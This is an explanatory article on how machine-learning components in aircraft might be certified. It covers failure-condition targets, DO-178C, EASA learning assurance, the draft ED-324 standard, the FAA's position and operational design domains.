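# Methods for Assuring Machine Learning in Aviation: Which Are Both Strict Enough and Practical

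## What aviation demands of software and why trained models do not fit

Civil aircraft depend on software to hold altitude, manage fuel and draw the artificial horizon. Before a new aircraft type may carry passengers, its manufacturer must convince a public authority that this software is safe enough. That authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. Industry and authorities have been developing their method of judging software since the late 1970s. Engineers write down what a program must do, then show piece by piece that it does this and nothing else.

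In machine learning, a developer collects examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a general-purpose formula until its outputs match the examples. The resulting model can do tasks that nobody knows how to program by hand, such as finding a runway in a hazy camera picture. But because no engineer wrote down the steps it follows, much of the usual evidence cannot exist, and anyone who wants to use such a model in an aircraft has to offer other evidence instead.

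### Failure conditions and their targets

Engineers begin assessing an aircraft system by asking what each possible failure would do to the aircraft and its occupants. They call that effect a failure condition. The American rule for large aeroplanes is section 25.1309 of the aviation regulations. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular that describes one acceptable way to meet the rule, sets a target for how often each class of failure condition may occur.

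| Failure condition | Effect | Target, average per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the crew | 1 in 10 million |
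| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 1 in 1 billion |

Failures with no effect on safety, such as a dead entertainment screen, have no target.

The figures allow a little leeway. For the two worst classes, an applicant may miss the target by a factor of three and still count as being "on the order of" it. The FAA also warns that a calculation alone will generally not establish that a catastrophic condition is improbable enough. The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic allows almost no leeway. The designer has to assume that any one component or connection will fail in flight, however reliable it is, and ensure that the aeroplane survives.

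The one-in-a-billion limit comes from dividing an allowed accident rate among possible failures. According to *AMJ 25.1309*, older European guidance on the same subject, history showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. The International Federation of Airworthiness says that all the systems of an aircraft together should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours, and that a typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could kill people. Each condition is therefore allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion per hour. This limit depends on a round guess at the number of such conditions.

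### How a function gets its level

Two documents from SAE International, an engineering society that writes industry standards, describe how to derive software requirements from a function. *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), known as ARP4754B, covers the development of the aircraft and its systems. It refers to the second document, *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), or ARP4761A, for the safety assessment, and to a third document, DO-178C, for software. SAE International was still clarifying ARP4754B in June 2026, when it published its *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026). The FAA circular that recognises the method, *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), names the previous edition, ARP4754A.

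The attitude display, which shows a pilot whether the aeroplane is banking, climbing or diving, illustrates the procedure. Assessors list the ways this function can fail. All the displays can fail, the main display can fail while a standby still works, or the display can show a false attitude without warning. Assessors then classify each failure by severity, and the worst classification applies to the function as a whole. In cloud, with no visible horizon, a pilot who follows a false display can lose control. The FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011) provides a ready-made list for small single-engine aeroplanes, which classifies total loss and a false display as catastrophic and loss of the main display alone as major.

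That classification determines the development assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously the developer must work. On a large aeroplane, a catastrophic failure condition leads to level A, hazardous to B, major to C, minor to D, and no safety effect to E. The attitude display is level A. The FAA rates the loss of a nearby-traffic display as minor when the display serves only the pilot's awareness, because the pilot remains responsible for looking out of the window. False traffic information ranges from minor to major, depending on what the display's alerts are for.

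Rushby points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that failure includes malfunction and unintended function as well as loss of function, and that the first two are often more serious. This matters for trained models because a plausible wrong answer may be harder to notice than a network that stops working.

The level also depends on what the designers allow the function to do. In the same FAA list, an autopilot that malfunctions without warning is major if it acts on a single axis with limited authority, hazardous if it acts on several axes with limited authority, and catastrophic if its authority is unlimited. The software could be identical in all three cases. Independence can also affect the level, because ARP4754A considers how many independent failure paths lead to the bad outcome and whether redundant functions rest on different requirements and designs. A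 developer who cannot produce level A evidence for a component can therefore change the system so that the component no longer needs it.

### What the probabilities leave out

The failure rates apply to failure conditions, not to software levels, so level A does not mean "software that fails once in a billion hours". The two scales are easy to confuse, and *DO-178C Guidance* from Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools, prints them side by side in one table. The rates suit parts that break at random, because an engineer can take the failure rate of a pump or a chip from service records, combine it with the rates of other parts, and compare the total with the target.

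A mistake in a program is in every copy from the first day and produces the same wrong output whenever the triggering input occurs, so it does not have a rate of that kind. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* states that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors.

The FAA explains that engineers traditionally found mistakes in simple systems through exhaustive tests and direct inspection. Complex systems have too many states for that, so the applicant may instead use development assurance, a disciplined process meant to catch errors in requirements, design and implementation. The process is stricter where the consequences of an error are worse. The authority accepts evidence that the developer followed the process as grounds for confidence in the software. This process does not demonstrate that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, and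 no test programme could run long enough to find out.

Trained models fall on both sides of this division. Their mistakes are design errors in the sense above, because the same picture gives the same wrong answer every time. Yet everybody expects them to make some mistakes, and a developer can measure their error rate on a set of test pictures. Conventional software has no such rate. It is far from obvious whether the rate may go into the probability calculation, since it holds only for pictures like the ones in the test.

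### Easier terms for light aircraft

The demands on small aeroplanes are lower. The FAA sorts these aeroplanes into four classes, each with its own targets and software levels for the primary system that performs a function.

| Class | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: typically one piston engine, up to 6,000 lb | 1 in 10,000, level C | 1 in 100,000, level C | 1 in 1 million, level C |
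| II: typically several engines or a turbine, up to 6,000 lb | 1 in 100,000, level C | 1 in 1 million, level C | 1 in 10 million, level C |
| III: typically over 6,000 lb | 1 in 100,000, level C | 1 in 10 million, level C | 1 in 100 million, level B |
| IV: typically commuter aeroplanes | 1 in 100,000, level C | 1 in 10 million, level B | 1 in 1 billion, level A |

The derivation is the same as for airliners but starts from a higher accident rate. Single-engine aeroplanes under 6,000 lb have had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in restricted visibility. The aeroplane's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 100,000 hours. Dividing that rate among about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions allows one per million hours for each.

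Cost was the motive for the tiers. Most fatal accidents in this kind of flying come from pilots' decisions, often because the pilot has lost track of terrain or weather, and better displays help pilots keep track of both. Many owners could not have afforded these displays under a single strict standard. The FAA cites its Capstone programme in Alaska, a demonstration of new avionics, as evidence that the tiers reduced accident rates.

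The last column matters most for machine learning. A method whose evidence reaches only level C can support only major failure conditions on an airliner, but on a Class I or II aeroplane it is enough, on paper, for a catastrophic one. That could open a market to methods that would otherwise look too weak.

The rule against catastrophic single failures also applies to light aircraft. An aeroplane with considerably more than ten catastrophic failure conditions, or with many complex systems, may have to meet stricter targets than its weight suggests, and highly automated designs are likely to fall into this group. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA plans to apply the one-in-a-billion target to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, so these may get no relief. The FAA introduced the four classes in 1999 with conventional software in mind, so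 it could still object to using a network where failure would be catastrophic.

### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C, published by the American standards body RTCA and, as ED-12C, by its European counterpart EUROCAE, is the usual route for showing that airborne software meets the requirements of its level. It consists mainly of objectives. Rapita Systems counts none at level E, 26 at D, 62 at C, 69 at B and 71 at A. The largest increase is between D and C. Level A has only nine more objectives than C, but the number that someone other than the developer has to verify rises from 8 to 33.

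Suppose a high-level requirement is that an aeroplane must give a warning when it descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. In *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski told Wong that such requirements express what the software should do at its boundary with the system and need not mirror its internal structure. Designers then refine the requirement into low-level requirements precise enough to program from: read the height, compare it with 500 feet, check the wheel switch, and light the lamp. A programmer writes a few lines of code for each.

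Traceability means that a reviewer can follow any line of code back to the requirement it serves, and any requirement forward to its code and tests. A line with no matching requirement is suspect because it might do something nobody asked for.

Testers write their tests from the requirements, run them, and then measure how much of the code the tests reached, which is called structural coverage. At level C the tests must execute every statement. At level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false, and at level A they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the wheels warning, level A requires one pair of tests in which only the height differs and another in which only the position of the wheels differs. If the tests don't reach some of the code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

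DO-178C leaves largely implicit why meeting 71 objectives should make software safe. A NASA project called Explicate '78, whose report the FAA holds, had to reconstruct the reasoning as an explicit argument that the standard achieves its purpose, which is to produce software that does its job with enough confidence in its safety to satisfy the airworthiness rules. The missing argument is mostly an academic matter for conventional programs, but anyone who wants to replace an objective with one that suits a neural network must first work out what the original was for.

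### How a network acquires its behaviour

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. In a network that finds runways, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel and the last outputs the positions of the runway's corners.

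At the start the weights are random and the answers worthless. In supervised learning, people supply thousands of pictures together with the right answers. The training program runs a batch of pictures through the network and computes a loss, a single number for how far the answers are from the right ones. It then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and nudges the weight in the helpful direction:

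new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

It repeats this many thousands of times. The developer then checks the result on pictures not used in training, because a network can do well on its training pictures and badly on others. Finally, the developer freezes the weights. The aircraft carries a fixed formula that responds consistently to the same input, so randomness is not the difficulty. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, makes the same point. It also reports that EASA will at first accept only models that developers train in this way, offline and with supervision.

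### Where the usual evidence breaks down

Traceability is the first demand that a trained model fails to meet. A runway finder can have a good high-level requirement, such as locating the runway's corners to within a certain error from three miles out, but a reviewer cannot trace it any further down because no individual weight is responsible for wet runways or for night. Each weight contributes a little to a vast number of answers, and practically all the weights may shift if the developer adds snowy pictures and retrains the model. A reviewer could not learn how the model handles snow by reading them. Bezzecchi and colleagues also see a problem one step earlier, because much of what the developer intends is never written as a requirement and instead emerges from the training examples. Those examples partly replace written requirements, but DO-178C has no review for them.

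Structural coverage also fits networks poorly, because they satisfy it too easily. The code that runs a network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies the simple function. Processing one picture runs all of it. The only significant decision in the loop depends on whether a neuron's sum is positive or negative, and one picture will produce both. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can yield 100 per cent coverage, so even a picture unrelated to the network's task could meet the coverage objective for level A.

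The measure works on ordinary programs because the branches in their code determine how they behave, whereas a network's behaviour depends on its weights. One alternative is to count the patterns of neurons that are on or off, since the network follows a different linear formula within each pattern. But 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Real inputs can produce only a fraction of these, though usually still far too many to check one by one.

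Without traceability and coverage, developers cannot make the usual argument that the software does nothing unintended. Unintended behaviour at the edge of the operating conditions is hard to detect, and good results on familiar data are weak evidence of good results on unfamiliar data. Developers also train networks on powerful computers with tools that may not suit safety-critical equipment. The finished network then runs on much smaller avionics hardware, where slight differences in arithmetic or software can change its outputs.

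### The industry's own account

The manufacturers reached much the same conclusion. In 2019 SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence, with members from companies, authorities and universities. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (2021), also numbered AIR6988 and ER-022, was the committee's first publication. It reviews existing standards for airborne and ground-based software, hardware and systems, assesses whether they are compatible with typical machine-learning development, and outlines what a new standard would need.

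The SAE International and EUROCAE committee has since summarized three differences between conventional software and machine learning in its slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Conventional engineering starts from knowledge, expressed as requirements and models, while machine learning starts from data. People design conventional software so that others can read and audit it, but humans cannot directly understand the complex design of a trained model. Source code traces to functional requirements, while the low-level design produced by machine learning does not trace directly to any functional need.

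Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the statement, together with an earlier industry study known as AFE 87, as concluding that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own. This is not a finding that networks are dangerous, and much of the traditional process still applies. Failure conditions can be assessed as before, because the assessment does not depend on the software's internals. The loop that performs the network's multiplications and additions is ordinary code that a team can develop under DO-178C. But the step from the intended function to the particular weights lacks evidence.

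Authorities differ on how to fill this gap. EASA prefers to write guidance first and approve products afterwards, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual applications and keep existing methods unless they are clearly inadequate. Both are cautious about uses where a failure would be severe. EASA will initially refuse trained models at levels A and B, and the draft industry standard goes no higher than level C. EASA also will not let a developer claim a lower level merely because the model is a small part of a larger system.

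### Two questions for every method

Any replacement for the missing evidence must come with a statement of the most severe failure condition it can support and the type of aircraft, since level C can correspond to a major failure condition on an airliner and a catastrophic one on a light single-engine airplane. The statement must also separate what the evidence shows about the model from what the surrounding design contributes. A proof that a network never gives a certain wrong command is evidence about the network, while a limit on the network's authority makes its errors less serious without making them less frequent.

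The method must also be practical. A method that works perfectly on a network of a few hundred neurons may be unusable on one that processes camera images. So it matters how large a model the method has handled, how much the work cost, whether the necessary tools are usable in a certification project, and whether an authority has accepted the result.

A method can do well on practicality and poorly on strictness, or the reverse. Collins Aerospace built a compact neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the company and the FAA agreed on a means of compliance for it, which is a method the FAA accepts for showing that the rules are met. This is about the strongest evidence of practicality on record. But the company chose the function because its stakes are low. The network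 only advises the pilot, who makes the decision, and its assurance level is D.

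## Assuring the development process: learning assurance and the draft industry standard

One response to the missing evidence is to keep aviation's trust in disciplined development and extend that discipline to data and training. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes development assurance as limiting the likelihood of errors that could affect safety. This reasoning also applies to machine learning, because a mislabelled picture or a wrong training setting is a development error too, and a team can look for it much as it looks for a wrong line of code.

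EASA calls this extension learning assurance. In the definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, it consists of planned and systematic actions which show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process such that the model meets its requirements, generalises and stays robust. Most of the disagreement about the method is over whether correcting errors in the process gives the model these properties, because careful work does not obviously lead to good behaviour when nobody designs the behaviour directly.

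### From a V to a W

Engineers usually draw a conventional project as a V. The left arm goes down from aircraft requirements through software requirements to code, and the right arm goes back up through tests, each opposite the requirement it checks. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) traces a W-shaped version to a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops machine-learning systems for aircraft. The W adds a second V because the team in effect builds its product twice, first as a trained model on a large computer and then as a program on the aircraft.

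The process starts with a safety assessment, which is largely the same as in any other project and sets the development assurance level. The later steps are easiest to follow with an example, such as a network that finds runways in camera images. The example's details are invented.

The team begins with requirements for the machine-learning constituent, which is the trained model plus the processing that prepares its inputs and interprets its outputs. They specify how far the network's estimates of the runway's corners may be from the true positions, how often it may miss a runway, and what it must output when the picture contains none. They also define the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which these requirements must hold, such as daylight, a minimum visibility and a range of approach angles. Reviewers then check whether the requirements are correct and complete.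 The document an auditor reads is much like one from a conventional project, except that some requirements include an allowed error rate, which would be unusual in the specification of a wheels-up warning.

In data management, the team translates the operating conditions into a specification of the airports, times of day and amounts of haze the pictures must cover. It collects the pictures, and people mark the corners by hand. The team then divides the pictures into a training set for adjusting the weights, a validation set for choosing between candidate models, and a test set that stays untouched until the end. EASA expects developers to state quality requirements for completeness, accuracy and labelling, and to check the data against them. The auditor sees the specification, the labelling instructions, the results of spot checks and a record of which picture went into which set.

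That last record matters because two consecutive frames from one approach are nearly identical. If one goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the network can score well from memory. An auditor can catch this from the records without understanding the network. Judging whether the pictures cover the operating conditions is much harder, and developers need separate methods for that.

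During model design, the team describes the network's layers, the loss and settings such as the step size. They justify each choice mostly by comparing it with alternatives they tried. An auditor can confirm that the team made these comparisons without using the test set, but cannot confirm that no better design exists.

Training produces the frozen weights and a log of the software versions, the settings and how the loss fell. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance requires the developer to identify the training environment. A developer who claims that this environment reliably produces a good model must also qualify it, which means showing that it is trustworthy enough to support that claim. EASA prefers developers to rely on the environment as little as possible and to concentrate on the finished model. That seems wise, because the usual training software is huge and was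 not written for aviation.

Verification of the trained model is the first formal check of how the network behaves. Testers run the network on the test set and compare the results with the requirements. EASA also expects tests with perturbed and unusual inputs, and a numerical limit on how much worse the model could perform on new images. The auditor can see each result beside its required value and ask for an explanation of each failure.

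During implementation, programmers convert the model into a form that runs on avionics. DO-178C and its hardware counterpart, DO-254, apply unchanged to the resulting code and electronics. The developer documents every transformation and shows that it has not degraded the model's behaviour. Another round of verification follows on the target equipment because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, nobody can judge how faithful the implemented model is to the trained one by inspecting pieces of software or hardware individually. The auditor sees a comparison of the assembled equipment's outputs with the trained model's. If the manufacturer later changes the processor, it must work out which objectives to meet again, since the earlier approval does not carry over automatically.

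EASA's scheme also includes an independent check of data and learning. People who did not build the model review the data sets and training records to confirm that the team managed them as planned. They can start early but cannot finish until the tests on the target platform are complete, because an unexpected failure there may expose a gap in the data. An auditor can use their report to see whether people with no stake in the model agree with the team's view of the records.

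These records provide a form of traceability. An auditor can follow a model version back through its training runs to the raw pictures, and confirm that the model on the aircraft is the one the team tested. Investigators can use the same records to look for the cause of an anomaly. But the records show only where the model came from, and do not connect any weight to a requirement. EASA tries to fill some of this gap with what it calls development explainability, for example heat maps that show which parts of a picture influenced an answer. Where engineers still cannot explain the model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures.

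### The draft standard

The industry's version of this process is a draft, numbered ED-324 at EUROCAE and ARP6983 at SAE International. It would sit between the system standard ARP4754B and the software and hardware standards, without changing any of them. An earlier article about its core, *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, called the planned document AS6983. SAE International uses AS for standards and ARP for recommended practices. The new prefix does not necessarily make the document weaker in practice, since ARP4754B is also an ARP and applicants normally follow it.

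The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE described the seventh draft of the standard to the FAA in August 2025. The draft covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and ground-based air traffic equipment. The first issue allows only models that are trained offline with supervised learning and do not adapt in operation. Developers must still determine the level through a functional hazard assessment, which identifies and classifies the failure conditions. They cannot use the document above level C (that is, at level A or B), or above the corresponding levels on two scales for air traffic software, AL 3 and SWAL 2.

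The committee describes the limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee's members, who include the authorities, have not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B. The limit therefore reflects how far the members could agree, not a calculation that learning assurance is good enough for a major failure condition and too weak for a hazardous one. As written, it even allows a network whose failure would be catastrophic on a Class I light aeroplane, where level C is enough.

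Below the limit, the objectives scale with the safety effect, so a model with less severe failure conditions needs less evidence. The constituent can be a container for several pieces of software and hardware, such as a camera system with its own processor, or one part of a single program. The draft needs both forms because a network may be most of a product or a small component of an otherwise conventional one.

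The first issue omits two large subjects, human factors and information security. *Securing Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2024), by the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body, complained that the drafters were protecting against accidental errors but not deliberate attacks, and called it imperative to include security from the first issue. The drafting committee approved a security subgroup in July 2025, too late for that issue. A developer who fully follows ED-324 will therefore still need other evidence that nobody can tamper with the training images.

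The schedule for ED-324 has slipped. SAE International's first ballot closed on 7 April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE then held a public consultation from 1 August to mid-September, announced in its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June 2026. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which came out that June, still lists ED-324 as under development, and Kirov's 2026 conference keynote, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, also describes it as a work in progress. EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, marks it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

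ED-324 thus appears to have still been unpublished in early October 2026. In August 2025 the committee expected to release the worked examples in the second quarter of 2026, about when the standard was due, but the working group's page now lists them for 30 June 2027. Developers may therefore have the standard's objectives for perhaps half a year before they have an official example of how to meet them.

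### What EASA has issued

EASA has not waited for the standard. Its documents look alike and repeat much of the same material, but they differ in legal weight.

| Document | Date | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Special condition SC-AI-01 | 2022 | Binds an applicant once EASA makes it part of the requirements for a particular product |
| Concept Paper, Issue 2 | 2024 | Guidance; EASA may refer to it within a project |
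| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Draft specifications with no force until EASA adopts them |
| Concept Paper, proposed Issue 3 | 3 June 2026 | Draft guidance; comments were due by 12 August 2026 |

An authority writes a special condition when a product has a novel feature that the ordinary rules do not cover. SC-AI-01 is a special condition for systems that contain machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues class special conditions as soft law, and a published special condition is not binding by itself. Once EASA includes it in the requirements for a product, the manufacturer has to comply. EASA and the applicant use a document called a Certification Review Item to settle how the applicant will show compliance. Several manufacturers have already applied by this route.

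The Concept Paper supplies most of the content. In Issue 2, EASA describes its objectives as usable but not yet definitive or detailed guidance, and warns that following them does not guarantee approval. They give applicants an early view of what EASA will probably ask for. Over 80 of the paper's 283 pages cover use cases, including a visual landing aid, an auto-taxi system from Boeing and a tool for air traffic controllers that predicts climb and descent rates. EASA states that the guidelines "have been partially applied" to these use cases, so the use cases do not demonstrate full compliance.

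The Concept Paper also sorts applications into AI levels, which are easy to confuse with assurance levels. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 a person and the system work as a team, and Level 3 is advanced automation. AI levels describe who does the work and who has authority over it, while assurance levels describe how much harm a failure could do. A Level 1 advisory tool can still have a serious failure condition if pilots are likely to believe a wrong answer.

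The notice of November 2025 is the first step towards formal rules. EASA issued it partly because of the EU's AI Act, a general law that leaves most requirements for aviation products to aviation law. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation safety regulation so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. These requirements cover such things as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. EASA presents the notice as its response to them, and wants to use the same framework in aviation domains that Article 108 does not mention.

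AVweb's September 2026 article *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual domains. EASA wants ED-324 to support this rulemaking and, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, has worried that the standard will arrive too late. For EASA to recognise it, the standard must serve both aircraft and air traffic systems, cover the whole path from constituent to model, and draw on a broad range of industrial practice. If the rules come first, manufacturers will have to provide learning assurance before the industry has agreed how to do so.

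The proposed Issue 3 of EASA's guidance, announced in EASA (2026), extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, where the human may be remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. EUROCAE's working group does not expect to finish even a gap analysis of reinforcement learning before June 2027. EASA's guidance is thus moving beyond both what the industry standard can support and the supervised models that EASA says it will accept at first.

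### The American route

The FAA's main public document, its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), offers guiding principles rather than a long list of objectives like EASA's. One principle separates learned AI, a model that no longer changes, from learning AI, which continues to adapt in service. Initial approvals will cover only learned AI. Another principle is to use the safety continuum, which means gaining experience first where less is at stake, for example with experimental aircraft, drones or cargo flights. The FAA also warns against personifying AI, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design the system.

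Under this principle, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, the FAA expects developers to show that a system's decisions are traceable to requirements. A neural network seems unlikely to meet that demand in the DO-178C sense. The demand more plausibly means that each measured behaviour must correspond to a written requirement, which developers can achieve.

An applicant agrees on the specifics with the FAA in an issue paper, which is roughly equivalent to EASA's Certification Review Item. Collins Aerospace followed this process for its cruise-altitude adviser. The company submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the data and training, and test results. The W-shaped process would have produced similar evidence.

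The FAA does not have full confidence in existing methods. Its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning says that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". A more recent American report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. The work behind it ended in September 2024, so it reflects the thinking of the roadmap's period. In later technical meetings with industry, the FAA set out what it wants to know about a trained model and raised an objection to ED-324.

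A manufacturer that wants to sell on both sides of the Atlantic may have to satisfy each authority separately. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicate certification, which their employers would pay for, could make machine learning uneconomic in aircraft. They suggest that the authorities use their existing safety agreement to accept each other's findings.

### Does a disciplined process yield a safe model?

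The argument for process evidence in conventional software depends on people making mistakes at identifiable steps and on reviewers being able to recognise those mistakes, as they can in a requirement or a line of code.

The argument fails at one step for trained models, because a network can make errors even if its developers made no mistakes. Suppose a team trains the runway finder twice, with the same pictures and settings but different random starting weights. The process records will be identical except for one number, the random seed. Yet the two networks will have different weights and will usually fail on somewhat different pictures. If one tends to miss wet runways at dusk, no review of the process will reveal it, because the developers did nothing wrong.

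The FAA's objection is of this kind. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency is concerned about the draft's emphasis on development processes over evaluation of the deployed model. EUROCAE gave the critics some help when it called the consultation draft a "Process Standard". The FAA would have applicants write requirements for six characteristics and then provide evidence that the deployed system meets them:

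- Precision is how closely the model's outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data.
- Behaviour includes the intended outputs, for inputs inside the operating conditions, and the unintended outputs, for inputs outside them.
- Expected error is a statistical measure of how wrong the model will be when it makes predictions in use.
- Level of confidence is a statistical assessment of how good a calculated output is.
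- Sensitivity is how much the output changes when something disturbs the input.
- Data completeness is whether the modelling data cover the range of valid inputs.

The list is more concrete than much of the guidance, but it has problems. By the FAA's definition, a badly wrong answer inside the operating conditions counts as intended behaviour, so only precision and expected error would reveal it. Data completeness is a property of the data, not the deployed model, and an auditor can't judge it without records of how the team collected and divided the pictures. In practice, the FAA therefore also needs a good deal of process evidence.

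A May 2024 NASA report on neural networks trained offline also starts with the evidence needed to assure such a component. It then makes preliminary suggestions for a certification process that would require that evidence.

Some certification specialists think the difficulty is overstated. Kim Wasson of the air taxi company Joby and Robert Voros of Merlin, which develops automated flight systems, took part in a 2025 panel at a conference of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA). AIAA's *Myths Busted! AI Systems Are Not Inherently Unsafe Concludes Aviation Experts* (2025) reports that the panel rejected the idea that machine learning is inherently unsafe and asked for familiar things: clear requirements, traceability to reduce human error, and functional hazard assessments. The institute's magazine, Aerospace America, lists the claim that all AI is non-deterministic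 among the myths from the event. On this account, an assurance method does not have to handle a component with random outputs, and much of the existing safety work still applies.

The panel was right about determinism, at least for frozen networks, though EUROCAE's working-group page still refers to AI's "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". But a deterministic component can still give the same wrong output every time it receives a given input. Traceability that reduces human error is worth having, but it does not address errors that no human made.

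In August 2025, ED-324's drafters gave the FAA a fuller defence of the draft. They described it as performance-based, with system-level requirements for model performance and data quality, and thresholds for acceptable error. The process includes verifying the trained model, so a developer cannot complete it without measuring the model's behaviour. The drafters also pointed to the restrictions around the process, in particular the level C limit and the exclusion of models that learn in flight.

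This reply answers the crude version of the objection, that a team could satisfy the standard with paperwork and a bad model. It also shows how much of the safety case lies outside the process. The system's designers set the thresholds, and the level C limit reduces the harm from errors but not their frequency. The drafters add that a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. When some errors are allowed, "correct" can only mean that the model fails no more often than its requirements permit, and someone has to measure whether that is true.

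Measurement in turn depends on the process. A score of 99 per cent on the test set means little if near-copies of the test pictures were in the training set, or if the labels are wrong in the same way in both. The score is credible only with controlled data and independent checks, and this is the best argument for learning assurance. It is a weaker claim than aviation makes for DO-178C, where authorities accept the process itself as grounds for confidence in the software.

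Several of EASA's objectives also require a result without giving a method for reaching it. For example, a developer must give a quantified limit on generalisation, but the W-shaped process does not explain how to calculate one. EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to look for concrete means of compliance. The work was carried out by Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA has published the project's final report, and the quality of the answers depends on the statistical and mathematical methods available.

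How much assurance must come from the development process also depends on the assurance level. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) found that, in the existing standards for level D, the system-level objectives treat a component as a black box, so a developer can meet them for a trained model by standard methods. A panellist named Ford says in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, not by how it was built, which is a reasonable position at level D. The conventional standard has 26 objectives at level D and 62 at level C, where it also requires tests to execute every statement in the code. A neural network meets that requirement trivially, so learning assurance is needed at level C as a substitute.

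Neither side has a convincing way to assure networks above level C. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that tests alone cannot justify the confidence that critical systems need, and that engineers must also understand nearly everything a critical component can do. They consider this infeasible for machine learning. If they are right, the FAA's measurements and the committee's process would stop being sufficient at about the same level, and making either stricter would not get a network to level A.

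## Showing that the data cover the operating conditions

A runway finder that does well on daylight pictures may fail at dusk, and a test set without dusk pictures will not reveal the failure. The draft standard's process and the FAA's six characteristics both rely on data that match the conditions of use. To check this, the developer needs a description of those conditions precise enough to compare with the pictures, which the operational design domain (ODD) provides.

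### From the operation to a list of parameters

The operational design domain (ODD) comes from the car industry, which uses it to describe where and when an automated driving system should work. Aircraft makers already write down operating conditions, but EASA considers the practice too informal for machine learning and the usual description too coarse to guide the choice of training data. EASA therefore asks for an operational domain that describes the conditions for the whole system, and an ODD that refines it for the machine-learning constituent.

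EASA does not prescribe a way to get from one to the other. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, propose five steps in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. First, the developer writes a concept of operations, which identifies the users, divides the tasks between them and the system, and describes scenarios, including some outside the intended conditions. Second, the developer sets out the operational domain as a table. Third, they break the system into functions and identify those that a trained model will perform. Fourth, they refine the table into the ODD, giving each parameter a range and a distribution and tracing it to its counterpart in the operational domain, if it has one. Finally, they use the ODD to choose the model's inputs and outline its architecture.

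An auditor can then trace the steps from the intended operation to the specification for the data sets. Werner and colleagues tried the framework on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks, and report a more detailed ODD than others had produced for the same function. A more detailed ODD can still omit operating conditions, and they acknowledge that the framework meets only some of EASA's objectives.

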